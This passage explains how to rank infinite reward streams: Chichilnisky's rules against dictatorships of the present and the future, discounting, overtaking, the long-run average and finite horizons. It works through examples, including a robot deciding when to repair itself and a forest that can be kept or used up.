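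Graciela Chichilnisky proposed two such principles in 1996, one ruling out a dictatorship of the present and the other a dictatorship of the future. She uses "dictatorship" in a wider sense than Arrow. There is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever the group prefers stream x to stream y, there is some date after which no change to either stream can reverse the preference. There is a dictatorship of the future if, whenever the group prefers x to y, there is some date before which no change to either stream can reverse it.

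Discounting fails the first requirement. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 29 periods is worth at most 0.47 today. A stream that is ahead by 0.5 in discounted value after 29 periods therefore stays ahead, even if it earns 0 and the other stream earns 1 in every later period.

Chichilnisky proved that a complete ranking that avoids both dictatorships and meets continuity and independence conditions must order streams by a sum of two parts. The first is a weighted sum of the rewards, with positive weights that have a finite total, as in discounting. The second depends only on how the stream behaves in the long run. If the rewards settle at some level, the second part could be that level.

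For streams that never settle, the second part again has no explicit description in general. Lauwers mentions that one can avoid this problem by restricting the ranking to streams with a well-defined limit or by using the lowest level to which a stream keeps returning.

Chichilnisky's rankings also violate stationarity, which can lead to procrastination. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 in every period until it spends one period repairing itself, which earns 0, and then earns 0.6 forever. Let the group's value be the average of the long-run level and the discounted value, where the discount factor is 0.5 and the discount weights add up to 1. Repairing at once is worth 0.45, repairing after one period 0.50, and repairing after ten periods almost 0.55. Never repairing is worth 0.50. Planning to wait one more period is always better, so the robot has no best plan. If it applies the same formula afresh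 in every period, it never makes the repair.

In *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden construct rules that keep stationarity and meet the main conditions behind Chichilnisky's proposal. Such a rule works like discounting, except that it gives the present no weight whenever the present is better off than the future. As a result, some changes that make everyone better off do not count as improvements. For example, the stream 1, 1/2, 1/3, … ranks no higher than a constant stream of 0, because each period is better off than those after it.

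### Comparing the ways out

The group could instead use the *long-run average*, which compares the average reward over the first T periods as T grows. It could also use *overtaking*, under which x is better than y if, from some period on, x's running total stays ahead of y's by at least some fixed amount. A planner with a *finite horizon* adds up the rewards to a fixed date and ignores the rest.

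A choice between two reward streams shows how these criteria differ from each other and from discounting. The first stream has a reward of 10 in period 1, the second has a reward of 15 in period 11, and all other rewards are 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 15 is worth 5.2 in period 1, so discounting favours the 10. Overtaking favours the 15. The long-run average is 0 for both streams, so it ranks them equally. A finite horizon favours the 10 if it ends before period 11, and the 15 otherwise.

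The second column of the table below adds a choice based on an example by Lauwers. The users of a forest can take 0.25 every period forever, or take 0.1 for eight periods and then 1 for the next eight, after which the forest is gone.

| Criterion | 10 in period 1 or 15 in period 11 | Use up the forest or keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting at 0.9 | 10 | Use it up |
| Sum over 10 periods | 10 | Use it up |
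| Sum over 100 periods | 15 | Keep it |
| Long-run average | Tie | Keep it |
| Overtaking | 15 | Keep it |
| Half discounted value at 0.9, half long-run level | 10 | Keep it |

If the users can choose how long to hold back, making the discounter more patient only delays the loss. At a discount factor of 0.99, the best plan is to hold back for 79 periods and use up the forest over the next 79. A planner with a horizon of 100 periods would hold back for 50 and use up the forest over the other 50, because an intact forest is worth nothing to that planner at the end.

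Maximising the long-run average protects the forest, but the average does not depend on what happens in any finite stretch of time. A robot that maximises it has no reason to avoid a million bad periods if things go well afterwards. The long-run average can also leave pairs of streams unranked, because some streams alternate between ever longer runs of good and bad periods and their averages never settle.

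Overtaking counts finite gains and satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, but it is incomplete. For example, it cannot rank the streams 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … . Their running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, … and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, …, so the lead changes in every period and neither stream overtakes the other. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) also proved in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams* that no value function can represent overtaking.

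A related criterion prefers x to y if x has the higher discounted value at every discount factor close enough to 1. This criterion ranks the first of those two streams higher, though it too leaves some pairs unranked. In a finite MDP with one group reward, the robot doesn't need to rank every possible stream. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that some policy in such an MDP is optimal at every discount factor close enough to 1, so the robot can follow that policy.

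Besides being incomplete, overtaking can require a large sacrifice for tiny gains. Suppose the first period can give up 1,000 so that every later period gains 0.001. After a million periods the gains equal the loss, and the total keeps growing from then on, so overtaking favours the sacrifice. At a discount factor of 0.9, the gains are worth only 0.009 today, so discounting rejects it. Arrow argued in 1999 that equal treatment, though reasonable in itself, can require more saving than one may morally ask of any generation. Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1960 derived discounting from a set of conditions that include stationarity and continuity, also preferred equal treatment on ethical grounds. But Lauwers reports that in 1975 Koopmans called denying distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin", because the present would have to give up so much for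 it.

Neither argument justifies a particular discount factor, and the choice matters a great deal. Lauwers reproduces a calculation by Fleurbaey and Zuber of how much a dollar invested today must return in 200 years for investing it to be better than spending it now. The threshold is about 16 dollars at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent and about 206 dollars at 2.7 per cent.

Discounting can also come from counting every period that happens equally, if the future may end. If the robot has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down for good after each period, its expected undiscounted total is the same as a discounted total with a factor of 0.9. But if the real chance is 1 per cent, this reasoning supports a factor of 0.99, and any further discounting needs another justification.
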